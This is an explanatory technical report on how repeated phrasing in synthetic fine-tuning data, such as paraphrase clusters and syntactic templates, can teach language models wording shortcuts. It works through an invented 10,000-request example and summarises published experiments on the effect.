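# Synthetic data in fine-tuning sets: how repeated phrasing affects model robustness, and how to detect paraphrase clusters and near-duplicates

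## Synthetic examples, paraphrase clusters and near-duplicates

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on example inputs and outputs. It follows pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which the model learns patterns from a very large amount of text. Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, often thousands of requests paired with good replies, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make similar replies more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a technique of post-training, the stage that refines a model's capabilities and behaviour. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, work in a specialist field or refuse harmful requests.

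Language models now write many of the examples in fine-tuning sets. An example is synthetic if a model wrote all or most of it. Developers commonly start with a few original examples or instructions, called seeds, and have a model turn each one into many variants. These variants often repeat one another in meaning, wording or sentence pattern. If a pattern always appears with the same answer in the training set, the fine-tuned model can learn to respond to the pattern and ignore the request's meaning. An audit of the set before training can find much of this repetition, and tests with reworded requests can show whether a finished model relies on the repeated patterns.

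### Why developers use synthetic examples

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), which describes NVIDIA's open-source tool for generating datasets, gives the usual reasons for using synthetic data: real data can be scarce, costly, sensitive, dangerous or impossible to obtain, and generation gives the developer more control over the dataset's size and composition. *Best Practices and Lessons Learned on Synthetic Data* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) adds that a developer can generate a balanced set, with extra examples for any class or language that has too few. Several of these reasons apply to training a model to refuse harmful requests, since real harmful requests may be scarce and may contain private details.

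Synthetic examples also work, at least as measured by test scores. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025), a small model fine-tuned on synthetic data did much better on every dataset than the same model fine-tuned on an equal amount of original seed data. Some of that gain probably comes from better answers rather than better questions. On the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, the small model did slightly worse when the generating model wrote both the questions and the answers than when it wrote only the answers.

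### How a generation pipeline produces clusters

In a simple pipeline, the developer first collects seed examples. A program puts a seed into a prompt with an instruction such as "write another request like this one", and sends the prompt to a language model repeatedly until there are enough replies. Filters discard malformed or wrong items. The remaining items go into the training set, each with a label or an answer from either the seed or a second model.

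Each seed example can yield hundreds of synthetic ones. Self-Instruct and Stanford Alpaca, two early projects that Liu and colleagues describe, gave a model a small set of sample instructions and asked it to produce more in the same format. Code Alpaca used this method to get 20,000 programming instructions from 21 seed tasks, or about 950 per seed. Developers still work this way. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), Qwen3 and DeepSeek models expanded seeds over several iterations to produce the science and mathematics part of one of NVIDIA's synthetic training sets.

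Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, built sets like this to vary the number of seeds while keeping the size of the set roughly steady. They took *k* seed problems from GSM8K, a collection of *n* school-level mathematics word problems, and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one (*n* − *k*)/*k* times. That gives 9 rewrites per seed when 10% of the problems are seeds, 19 when 5% are, and 999 when 0.1% are. Each rewrite is a new problem with the same structure as its seed, so it resembles the seed less closely than a paraphrase would.

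Much of the close resemblance among the variants comes from calling a model repeatedly without showing it its earlier output. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for five exam questions in introductory biology and computer science, and did this 200 times, clearing the conversation after each round. The model had no record of its earlier questions, so it kept returning to the ones it was most likely to produce. Of the 250 questions in the last 50 rounds, 34% repeated a question from the first 50 rounds.

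The rate varied widely by subject. In the same set-up, 8.4% of late prompts for creative writing and 4% of late ideas for sustainable packaging were repeats. These figures come from one run per subject, and they depend on how repeats are measured. Lingo and Chhajer identified repeats by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. When they measured the same packaging ideas with a different embedding model at the same cut-off, the rate fell from 4% to 0.8%. The 34% is therefore good evidence that repetition can be heavy in a narrow subject, but it doesn't reliably predict the rate in other sets.

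Models' favourite phrasings seem to come largely from post-training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises several earlier findings on this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly, makes its output less varied than fine-tuning alone does. One suspected cause is typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer text that sounds familiar. After such training, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, repeated answers to the same question fell into a single cluster of meaning. Researchers also traced a stock motif in model-written fiction, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of an open model. A model can therefore pick up habits from its training set and repeat them in the text it writes for the next model, and *Is Convergence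 Inevitable?* (2026) cites work in which student models produced even less varied output than their teachers.

Clusters are still not inevitable. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models and found that the models could produce varied poems, but only with very large samples or unusual prompts. Variety also depends on what goes into the pipeline. Methods that expand a small seed set often inherit its limited variety, as *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) observes, while pipelines that feed in more varied material get more varied output. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a model rewrote real posts one by one to remove toxic content, and the rewritten set was slightly more diverse than the original and much more diverse than a set of purely synthetic conversations. *FineInstructions* (2026)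 describes about 1.08 billion instructions made by fitting 4.3 million sentence frames to a huge collection of documents. No frame accounts for more than 0.09% of the total (nearly a million instructions), and most frames produced fewer than a thousand.

### Copies, near-duplicates, semantic duplicates and templates

Suppose the seed is "How do I reset the password on my home router?", and a model asked for three rewordings returns these:

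- "How can I reset the password on my home router?"
- "Which steps give our Wi-Fi box a new login code?"
- "How can I reset the password on my home router?"

The "How can I" sentence appears twice, character for character, so the set contains an exact copy. That sentence is also a near-duplicate of the seed, meaning that most of its words (nine out of ten) appear in the seed too. The sentence about the Wi-Fi box shares no words with the seed but asks for the same thing. This makes it a semantic duplicate, an example that has the same meaning as another or poses the same task, whether or not the two share words. All three outputs belong to one paraphrase cluster, a group of training examples that are rewordings of one another.

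The question "How do I hide the camera in my guest bathroom?" differs from the seed in both meaning and the right response, since a model should help with the router and not with the camera. But the two questions have the same sequence of parts of speech, down to the two nouns at the end. A sequence like this that recurs across many texts is called a syntactic template. This pair is harmless, even useful, in a training set because the template occurs with both responses. A template becomes a problem when nearly all its examples call for the same response.

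Prompts that share most of their words can also differ in meaning. "How do I reset the password on my neighbour's router?" shares nine of its ten words with the seed, which makes it a near-duplicate, but a cautious developer might want a different response to it. Deleting either prompt as redundant would remove the contrast that trains a model to take the whole sentence into account.

Papers use these terms inconsistently. Lingo and Chhajer apply "near-duplicate" to pairs like "smart water bottle" and "intelligent hydration vessel", which are semantic duplicates in the terms above. *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on models that screen chatbot conversations for harm in Southeast Asian languages, uses the same word for examples with repetitive sentence structures. The differences matter because each kind of repetition needs its own detector. CuratorKIT, an open-source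 library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), has one detector for identical texts, one for texts that share many short runs of characters, and one for texts with similar embeddings. All three would very probably miss the camera question, since none checks grammatical patterns.

### Robustness to wording

In this audit, a model is robust if it gives the same answer when a request is reworded without changing its meaning. Bengio and colleagues define robustness much more broadly, as behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances, including deliberate attacks. The narrow definition is easier to test, but it leaves a lot out. A model that refused every request would be perfectly robust by this definition but useless, so a robustness score means little without an accuracy score.

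*Seed-Coder* (2025), which describes a family of code models, notes that model-written instructions tend to be complete and well structured, while real users' prompts are more casual and varied. A model fine-tuned on synthetic instructions will therefore receive many user prompts that are very different from its training examples.

Rewording prompts can help make a model less sensitive to phrasing. For SEA-Guard, Tasawong and colleagues had a model write several paraphrases of each prompt and kept the response fixed, so that the screening model would learn to rely on intent rather than phrasing. How much this helps should depend on what the paraphrases vary. If all twenty rewordings of a question are also questions, they don't show the model how to treat the same request phrased as a command.

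Model collapse is a separate problem. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes it as a progressive drift away from the original data when successive models train on the output of earlier ones. Paraphrase clusters can arise when a single model writes a single training set.

### The running example: 10,000 requests

Every worked calculation in the audit uses one invented training set. It contains 10,000 requests for fine-tuning an assistant, each labeled "answer" or "refuse". People wrote 2,000 of the requests. A language model wrote the other 8,000 by rewording each of 400 seed requests 20 times, and the seeds are not in the set. Each label applies to half of the human requests and half of the synthetic ones.

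Each request is either a question or a command, and a rewording keeps the form of its seed. Among the synthetic requests, 90% of those with the label "refuse" are commands, and 90% of those with the label "answer" are questions. Among the human requests, form and label are unrelated, and for simplicity, half the requests with each label are questions.

| Source and label | Questions | Commands | Total |
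|---|---|---|---|
| Human, "answer" | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Human, "refuse" | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Synthetic, "answer" | 3,600 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Synthetic, "refuse" | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| Whole set | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Questions and commands are equally common, and so are the two labels, so a developer who checked only those totals would think the set was well balanced. But a rule that answers every question and refuses every command would match the label on 8,200 of the 10,000 requests while ignoring their content. Sentence form is therefore a potential shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training set but not in general.

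The synthetic exceptions to the rule also have little variety for their number. The 400 harmless commands and 400 harmful questions come from only 40 seeds, with 20 rewordings per seed. People wrote each of the 1,000 human exceptions as a separate request.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern has been reported in real datasets. In the SEA-Guard paper, Tasawong and colleagues report that safe examples in synthetic safety datasets are frequently questions while harmful ones appear as commands, and they filtered their own data partly for that reason. The observation comes from *Shortcut Learning in Safety* by Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), who found the pattern in the training set of WildGuard, another model that screens requests for harm. One of WildGuard's safe examples is "How do I crush the competition and come out on top?" Its harmful examples include requests for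 a blog post shaming a teenager, a threatening fake email to a colleague, and a statement belittling younger employees. These three differ in topic, but all are commands, opening with "Write", "Create" and "Generate". The 2025 paper describes safe requests as "typically" questions and says harmful ones "tend to be" commands, which is consistent with a strong regularity with exceptions but doesn't establish a figure like 90%.

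## How wording becomes a signal during fine-tuning

A model fine-tuned on the running example can learn to answer every question and refuse every command, although nobody meant to teach it that rule. This can happen because of how training turns errors into changes in the weights.

### How training rewards a predictive feature

For each training example, the model assigns a probability to the correct label. The training program converts that probability into a loss, usually its negative logarithm, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The program then calculates the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each weight, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this for each batch of examples. Any change that makes the correct labels more likely lowers the loss, regardless of why the features it relies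 on go with those labels.

A very simple model might have a single weight, attached to sentence form. Raising the weight makes the model more likely to refuse commands and to answer questions. The weight starts at zero, so the model gives both labels a probability of 0.5. Each request pushes the weight up or down by the model's error, which is 1 minus the probability of the correct label. The 8,200 requests that fit the rule push up by 0.5 each and the 1,800 exceptions push down by 0.5 each, for a net upward push of 3,200. The weight rises until the model gives a probability of 0.82 to refusing a command and to answering a question, where the pushes cancel out because 8,200 × 0.18 equals 1,800 × 0.82. By then the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47, even though the model has learned nothing about what any request means.

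A real language model has billions of weights, and pre-training has already given it features that track meaning. A rule about content would be right on all 10,000 requests, so training rewards it more strongly than the form rule. But learning the form rule weakens that reward. At the start, the errors add up to 5,000 (10,000 × 0.5), and they all push the model towards a feature that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Once the model has learned the form rule, the errors add up to only 2,952, so this push is 41% weaker. Half of the remaining error comes from the 1,800 exceptions.

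*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with a small example, in which a network had to separate two classes of points on a plane. In one arrangement, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After the points were shifted slightly, a straight line could separate the classes by horizontal position alone, and the network ignored the vertical position.

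A network can also learn a shortcut instead of the true rule when the shortcut is less accurate but simpler. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a small network whose correct label depends on whether two inputs differ. Neither input predicts the label on its own, but a third input matches it in most examples. They proved that the network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. If the exceptions, where the third input doesn't match the label, become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows, the network ends up wrong on nearly all of them, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut. When exceptions make up a fixed share of the data, like the 18% in the running example, they have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true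 rule but keeps the shortcut as well. Their network started from random weights, so a pre-trained language model may well learn meaning more easily than their network learned the true rule.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) offers a way to estimate when a learner should give up a shortcut. It treats learning as compression, so the best rule is the one that needs the fewest bits in total. That total is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, plus *N* times the average number needed to correct its errors on one example, where *N* is the number of examples. As *N* grows, the best choice shifts from the rule with the short description to the accurate one. In the running example, correcting the form rule's errors takes 0.68 bits per request, or about 6,800 bits in all. A perfect content rule needs no corrections, so it becomes the better choice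 if its description is less than 6,800 bits longer than the form rule's. Pre-training probably reduces this extra length, since a model that already distinguishes many harmful topics needs only a short addition.

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, with the digit's colour as an easy but unreliable clue. The features the networks relied on changed with the amount of data in the way the theory predicted. The theory also predicts that enough additional data can lead a learner to replace a sound rule with a more complicated clue that works better in training but fails elsewhere.

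### Why rewording strengthens the reward

Each rewording of a seed is a separate training example and contributes separately to the weight updates. If the developer in the running example had kept one rewording per seed, the set would contain 400 synthetic requests and 2,000 human ones. The form rule would fit 360 of the synthetic requests and 1,000 of the human ones, or 57% of the total. Using 20 rewordings per seed raises the rule's accuracy to 82% without adding any topics or new kinds of exception.

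Training on rewordings of a request strengthens the link between the features they share and their label. Twenty versions of a question about a router share a topic and a sentence form, and all are labeled "answer". The topic helps the model predict the label for those 20 requests, while the sentence form helps it do so for 7,200 synthetic requests generated from 360 seeds. Training therefore moves the weight on sentence form in a consistent direction many more times.

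Networks also tend to learn more frequent features sooner. Tachet des Combes and colleagues analysed a simplified network with two classes. If one class makes up 80% of the examples and inputs are of equal size, the network reaches a given level of confidence on that class about four times as fast as on the other. The proof assumes that each class consists of a single repeated input, so it applies more closely to exact copies than to paraphrases.

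Clusters also make the exceptions less useful. Because the 800 synthetic exceptions come from only 40 seeds, a model could keep the form rule and memorise 40 special cases instead of learning what makes a request harmful. The compression argument supports this, because 40 special cases take fewer bits to describe than 800 unrelated ones. However, Marty and colleagues assume the examples are independent and didn't test clusters.

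### How much the synthetic share matters

Let *s* be the synthetic share of the set. The form rule is right on 90% of synthetic requests and on 50% of human ones, so its accuracy is

0.9 × *s* + 0.5 × (1 − *s*) = 0.5 + 0.4 × *s*

When 80% of requests are synthetic, the rule fits 82% of all requests. When 20% are synthetic, it fits 58%, made up of 1,800 of the 2,000 synthetic requests and 4,000 of the 8,000 human ones. The table varies both the synthetic share and the percentage of synthetic requests that fit the rule.

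| Synthetic share | 50% of synthetic requests fit | 70% fit | 90% fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 54% | 58% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 80% | 50% | 66% | 82% |

The shortcut therefore works only if the wording varies with the answer and synthetic examples make up a large share of the set. If only half the synthetic requests fit the rule, the rule does no better than guessing, whatever share of the set is synthetic.

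The incentive to learn the rule falls faster than these accuracies suggest. When the synthetic share drops from 80% to 20%, the rule's lead over guessing shrinks by a factor of four, from 32 percentage points to 8. But the most the rule can reduce the average loss shrinks by a factor of about 17, from 0.22 to 0.013. A modest amount of human data with no link between form and label can therefore weaken the incentive a lot.

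A high share of training examples with an irrelevant pattern doesn't guarantee a worse model. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 models of three sizes on sets in which either 10% or 90% of the examples had such a pattern. In one set, for example, correct answers always contained a date. Accuracy was often lower at the higher share, and it fell sharply when the training answers to questions about a document were all "no answer". In some mathematics tests, accuracy stayed level or rose. Most of these patterns were in the responses rather than the prompts, so the results bear only indirectly on prompt wording.

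### Small clusters with unusual wording

The share condition holds for a feature like sentence form, which every request has. Rarer wording can become a signal with far fewer examples. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released its fine-tuning set of about 940,000 prompts. Roughly 250 of those prompts ask when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correct the mistake. The finished model also rejected true claims in questions of the same form. For example, when asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't invented it.

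Those 250 prompts are less than 0.03% of the set. Their share of the prompts with that wording seems to be what matters, and few others with that wording can have contained a true claim. Murray and colleagues tested this by training models on different mixtures. Removing the corrections made the model reject fewer true claims, and so did adding questions about real inventions. Wording wasn't the only cause. The 250 prompts belonged to a collection of about 11,000 that taught the model to push back against users, and leaving out the whole collection also reduced false rejections.

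Another link in the same data was much more common and mostly harmless. When a mathematics prompt had two numbered parts, the response contained the phrase "I hope it is correct" 93% of the time, in more than 100,000 examples, and the model learned this pattern. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same link from a separate audit of 10,000 examples. In tests by Murray and colleagues, models trained without the phrase never produced it, so the pattern came from fine-tuning, not pre-training.

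Formatting can have a similar but more harmful effect. One of Tülu 3's mathematics sets used LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, in 23% of its prompts, compared with 0.07% in the others. In that set, 65% of responses called on a Python mathematics library that the model can't run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics problems without changing their content, the model used the library 50% more often, frequently made up the library's output, and got more answers wrong. Later training stages strengthened some habits of this kind and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them. Versions of the model with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights all learned the links that the researchers checked.

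### Repetition without a link to the answer

Suppose half the rewordings of every seed were questions and half were commands. The form rule would be right half the time, and the updates to the simple model's single weight would cancel out. The model would still see each seed's content 20 times, which raises the separate risk of memorisation.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how many times text must be repeated before a model reproduces it. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to a fine-tuning set of 75,000 examples, repeating each one between 1 and 50 times, then prompted each model with the text that preceded each item. Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B reproduced at least half of the items that appeared 10 times. Gemma-3-1B reached that level only at 50 repeats, and VaultGemma-1B, pre-trained with a privacy-protecting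 method, never reached it. Training went through the set three times, so 10 copies meant 30 exposures. The copies were exact, so the same thresholds probably don't apply to paraphrases.

Repetition can even improve a model. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions, keeping the number of weight updates at 51,200. Training on 1,600 examples 32 times gave an average accuracy of 39% on three hard mathematics and science tests, compared with 17% for training on 51,200 examples once. Part of the gain came from models finishing more of their responses, 89% after 32 passes compared with 24% after one. The researchers don't have a full explanation for the rest. They hadn't planted any link between wording and answer, but the result is still a good reason not to treat repetition as a fault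 in itself.

### An experiment with one template per domain

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, built a training set in which sentence pattern and subject area always went together. They define a domain as an area of knowledge, such as geography. A sentence pattern, or syntactic template, is spuriously tied to a domain when it's significantly more frequent in that domain than in the whole dataset. If "refuse" counts as a domain, the running example meets this definition, because commands make up 82% of requests with that label and 50% of the whole set.

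The experiment used pairs of facts from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France. Each pair belonged to one of 17 relations, including country, occupation and genre, and each relation served as a domain with its own template. Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on the 21,606 examples for three epochs. They then gave the models the first half of a pair and scored whether the models completed it correctly.

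The test prompts came in five kinds. The examples are for the country relation, and X stands for the first half of the pair.

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … |
| Synonym | Words, but not the template or the meaning | X is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … |
| Antonym | Key words become their opposites | X is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … |
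| Disfluent | Random words fill the same template | X operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … |
| Paraphrase | The template, but not the meaning | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between X and … |

Each prompt also came in two versions. The in-domain version used the template the model had seen with that relation, and the cross-domain version put the same pair into another relation's template. The table gives the share of correct completions for the instruction-tuned models, with in-domain results first.

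| Kind of prompt | 1B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 / 0.42 | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.94 / 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 / 0.40 | 0.91 / 0.43 | 0.93 / 0.42 |
| Antonym | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.90 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.63 | 0.84 / 0.50 |

With the exact training wording, accuracy was 0.92 to 0.94 when the template matched the domain and 0.40 to 0.51 when it came from another domain. Accuracy on in-domain paraphrases increased with model size, from 0.53 to 0.75 to 0.84, but the drop on exact wording was no smaller in larger models. Versions of the models without instruction tuning showed much the same pattern.

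The errors suggest that the models used the template to decide which relation a prompt was about. Given Catalonia, a model answered "Spain" in the template for countries and "province" in the template for what kind of thing something is. This was reasonable to learn from this set, because every template was a neutral statement that X goes with Y, and nothing else in the prompt identified the relation. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that models can learn to treat a template as a signal, but weaker evidence that they prefer the template when the words also make the request clear, as they do in the running example.

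The antonym scores also need careful interpretation, because not every antonym prompt reverses the original meaning. The models did about as well on antonyms as on synonyms, which Shaib and colleagues take as a sign that syntax can override meaning. But in the country example, to "lack a detachment" is roughly to have an association, so the two reversals cancel out. Other antonym prompts do reverse the meaning, for instance by stating that X "rarely connects to" Y.

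In this experiment, models usually failed to answer correctly when a familiar template was filled with random words. These disfluent prompts scored between 0.13 and 0.24 in-domain. Zewe, however, writes in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that models often answered correctly even when the question was complete nonsense.

### Could the models have memorised the pairs?

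Shaib and colleagues found that their models lost about half their accuracy when only the template changed. Memorising that Paris goes with France could explain why a model completes a nonsensical prompt correctly, but it can't explain this loss. They argue that a model relying on memorised pairs would do well on every kind of prompt, whichever domain the template came from.

The reply doesn't rule out some memorisation. With exact wording, the models still completed 40% to 51% of pairs under the wrong template, and they may have known many of those pairs from pre-training. So the drop between templates is better evidence of a shortcut than any single correct answer to a strange question.

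### Tests on existing models

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the same effect in models they hadn't fine-tuned themselves. They used parts of FLAN, a collection that fits many tasks into fixed prompt templates. For each item, they labeled the templates in which the model answered correctly as in-domain and the rest as cross-domain. They then changed the wording and compared the two groups. The table gives the scores for synonym prompts, with in-domain first.

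| Task | OLMo-2-7B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short posts | 0.85 / 0.48 | 1.00 / 0.44 | 0.69 / 0.36 | 0.33 / 0.33 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.53 / 0.22 | 0.44 / 0.21 | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| News summaries | 0.53 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.30 | 0.81 / 0.38 | – |
| Common-sense reasoning | 0.33 / 0.10 | 0.78 / 0.57 | 0.80 / 0.64 | – |

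Effects differed by model and task. On synonym prompts, OLMo-2-7B and the two GPT models did worse cross-domain on all four tasks, while Llama-4-Maverick's scores barely changed on either of the two tasks it was tested on. Shaib and colleagues interpret Llama's stable scores on sentence pairs as a sign of memorisation. Results for other kinds of prompt were less regular. On news summaries, for example, GPT-4o-mini's score for antonym prompts rose from 0.47 in-domain to 0.70 cross-domain.

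The method also makes some drop in scores likely. A template counts as in-domain because the model succeeded with it, so a close rewording of it should do better than a rewording of a template that failed. This would happen even if some templates were harder to follow and the model had learned no link between template and domain. Also, OLMo-2-7B is the only one of the four models known to have trained on these tasks. The scores are therefore good evidence that the models depend on wording, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning on FLAN caused it. Shaib and colleagues also found that learned links between sentence patterns and domains can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

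They didn't test reasoning models, and the four models they tested are now old. Newer models' answers can still depend on wording in odd ways. Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, about the same sum in dozens of phrasings, 20 times each. It wrongly said no all 20 times to "Is this true: 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" They found no clear grammatical pattern in the failing phrasings and didn't trace the error to particular training examples.

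## What experiments show about the share and variety of synthetic examples

Shaib and colleagues built a training set in which template and domain always went together. Ordinary synthetic data has looser patterns, which may be too weak to do the same harm. Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected ordinary synthetic data to strengthen a well-known shortcut, but in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* they found that it mostly didn't.

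### A test that expected harm

The task was natural language inference, in which a model is given a premise and a hypothesis and must classify whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The training data came from MultiNLI, a large human-written collection of such pairs. Models trained on MultiNLI often learn a lexical overlap shortcut, predicting entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. HANS, a separate test set, contains pairs designed to expose this shortcut and two related ones. For example, "The nurse thanked the pilot" doesn't entail "The pilot thanked the nurse", although both contain the same words.

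Zhang and Pavlick first fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B to write new pairs. Given a label, it produced a premise and a hypothesis to match, and it wrote about 1.8 million pairs in all. They then took six classifiers, also based on Llama-2-7B, that had already trained on between 0 and 391,722 MultiNLI pairs. They trained each one further on three kinds of set:

- **Original:** pairs from MultiNLI itself.
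- **Synthetic:** a random sample of the model-written pairs.
- **Biased synthetic:** model-written pairs chosen so that every entailment had full lexical overlap and no other pair did.

The sets held 18,020, 36,040 or 73,080 pairs, with equal numbers for each label.

On MultiNLI's own test, classifiers with little earlier training gained about as much from synthetic pairs as from original ones, provided the set was large enough. Zhang and Pavlick predicted that accuracy on HANS would fall at the same time, but the predicted pattern appeared at only one of the six starting points, the classifier that had already seen 20,000 pairs. The classifier trained on all of MultiNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss didn't grow steadily with more synthetic data. In most settings, the original pairs raised accuracy on HANS more than the synthetic ones did, or lowered it less, so synthetic data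 was still worse for HANS accuracy, though by less than Zhang and Pavlick had expected.

The biased set gave the worst results in almost every test, and accuracy on the HANS pairs with full word overlap but no entailment dropped towards zero. This shows that the classifiers could learn the shortcut from synthetic data when the link between overlap and entailment was strong enough.

The share of pairs with full overlap helps explain why the random sample did so little harm.

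| Label | Original pairs with full overlap | Synthetic pairs with full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 1.64% | 3.85% |
| Neutral | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| Contradiction | 0.13% | 0.24% |

Full overlap was about twice as common in the synthetic pairs as in the original ones, but it rose under all three labels, so it was barely better at predicting the label. Among pairs with full overlap, "entailment" was the correct label for 90% of the original pairs and 92% of the synthetic ones. Full overlap was also rare, occurring in only about 1.4% of pairs in a synthetic set with balanced labels. In the running example, by contrast, the clue is whether a request is a question or a command, so it is present in every request.

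The generating model was given a label, not a seed example, so the experiment didn't deliberately create paraphrase clusters. The model had learned to write pairs from MultiNLI, so it probably reproduced that dataset's patterns more than it added its own. Zhang and Pavlick warn that they studied one task and one kind of bias, and that other biases may behave differently.

Human-written data also contains shortcuts, which makes it an imperfect standard of comparison. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a small model trained on SNLI, another human-written collection of premises and hypotheses, reached 89.4% accuracy. A second copy given only the hypotheses reached 61.6%, when guessing would give 33.3%. A hypothesis alone can't show whether it follows from a premise, so the model must have relied on wording that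 goes with particular labels. Synthetic data can therefore match human data on robustness and still contain many shortcuts.

### Replacing human examples with synthetic ones

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) kept the number of training examples fixed and raised the synthetic share from 0% to 100%. They used eight datasets, four for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about a text. They generated the synthetic examples with GPT-3.5-Turbo and trained Llama 3 8B on the mixtures.

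Replacing the first 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones reduced accuracy only a little, but replacing the last 10% often reduced it more than the first 90% had. Ashok and May then tested synthetic shares close to 100% in more detail, using 5,000 training examples for most datasets. Models trained on 97.5% synthetic data beat those trained on 100% for every dataset, so as few as 125 human examples made a difference. The pattern held when they trained a different model, when a stronger model wrote the synthetic examples, and when they used sets of 3,000. Results with sets of 1,000 were noisier and included some exceptions.

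One study estimated that for WANLI, a dataset of premises and hypotheses, adding 200 human examples to a synthetic set helped as much as adding more than 17,000 synthetic ones.

The running example is 80% synthetic, which would put it on the flat part of this curve, but Ashok and May's synthetic data was better in two ways. First, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote one example for each human example, working from the same source text, so the synthetic examples covered as wide a range of texts as the human ones. The running example's 8,000 synthetic requests come from only 400 seeds. Second, Ashok and May corrected a strong link between an example's label and whether it was synthetic. When no label was specified, GPT-3.5-Turbo made about 90% of its claims true, compared with 33% to 60% in the human datasets, so they specified a label for each claim.

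Later tests don't agree on a threshold. In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models, ranging from 124 million to 8 billion parameters, on about 20,000 examples of answering questions about long texts and completing short stories. Making just 10% of the examples synthetic raised the loss on human-written test items, and larger shares raised it further. The choice of measure probably explains part of the disagreement. Test loss depends on how much probability a model assigns to the exact words of a human answer, so it can rise when the model's style changes, even if its answers are still correct.

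In pre-training, a high synthetic share can help. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports a test of shares from 10% to 90% of 21 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Average benchmark scores rose from 13.8 with unaltered web text to a peak of 16.8, on a plateau between 60% and 80% synthetic. The synthetic text replaced web pages, not examples that people had written for the task. The effect of a given share therefore depends on the quality of what it replaces. This is also true in fine-tuning, where *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* attributes much of its gain to synthetic answers with better formatting and clearer reasoning than the originals.

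### Adding synthetic examples to a small human set

Developers with little human data usually add synthetic examples to it instead of replacing any. The synthetic share then rises with the size of the set, so a high share can go with better results. In *Augmenting Human-Annotated Training Data with Large Language Model Generation and Distillation* (2025), a study of automatic assessment of written answers to open questions, performance peaked at about 200 added synthetic examples, when the set was about 80% synthetic. Adding more brought no improvement.

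Zhu and colleagues tested two tasks, starting with about 2,000 human examples and adding more and more synthetic ones. For questions about long texts, the additions lowered the test loss, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again once the synthetic share reached about 80%. For short stories, performance gradually fell as the synthetic share grew. The synthetic stories differed much more from the human ones than the synthetic questions did from the human questions.

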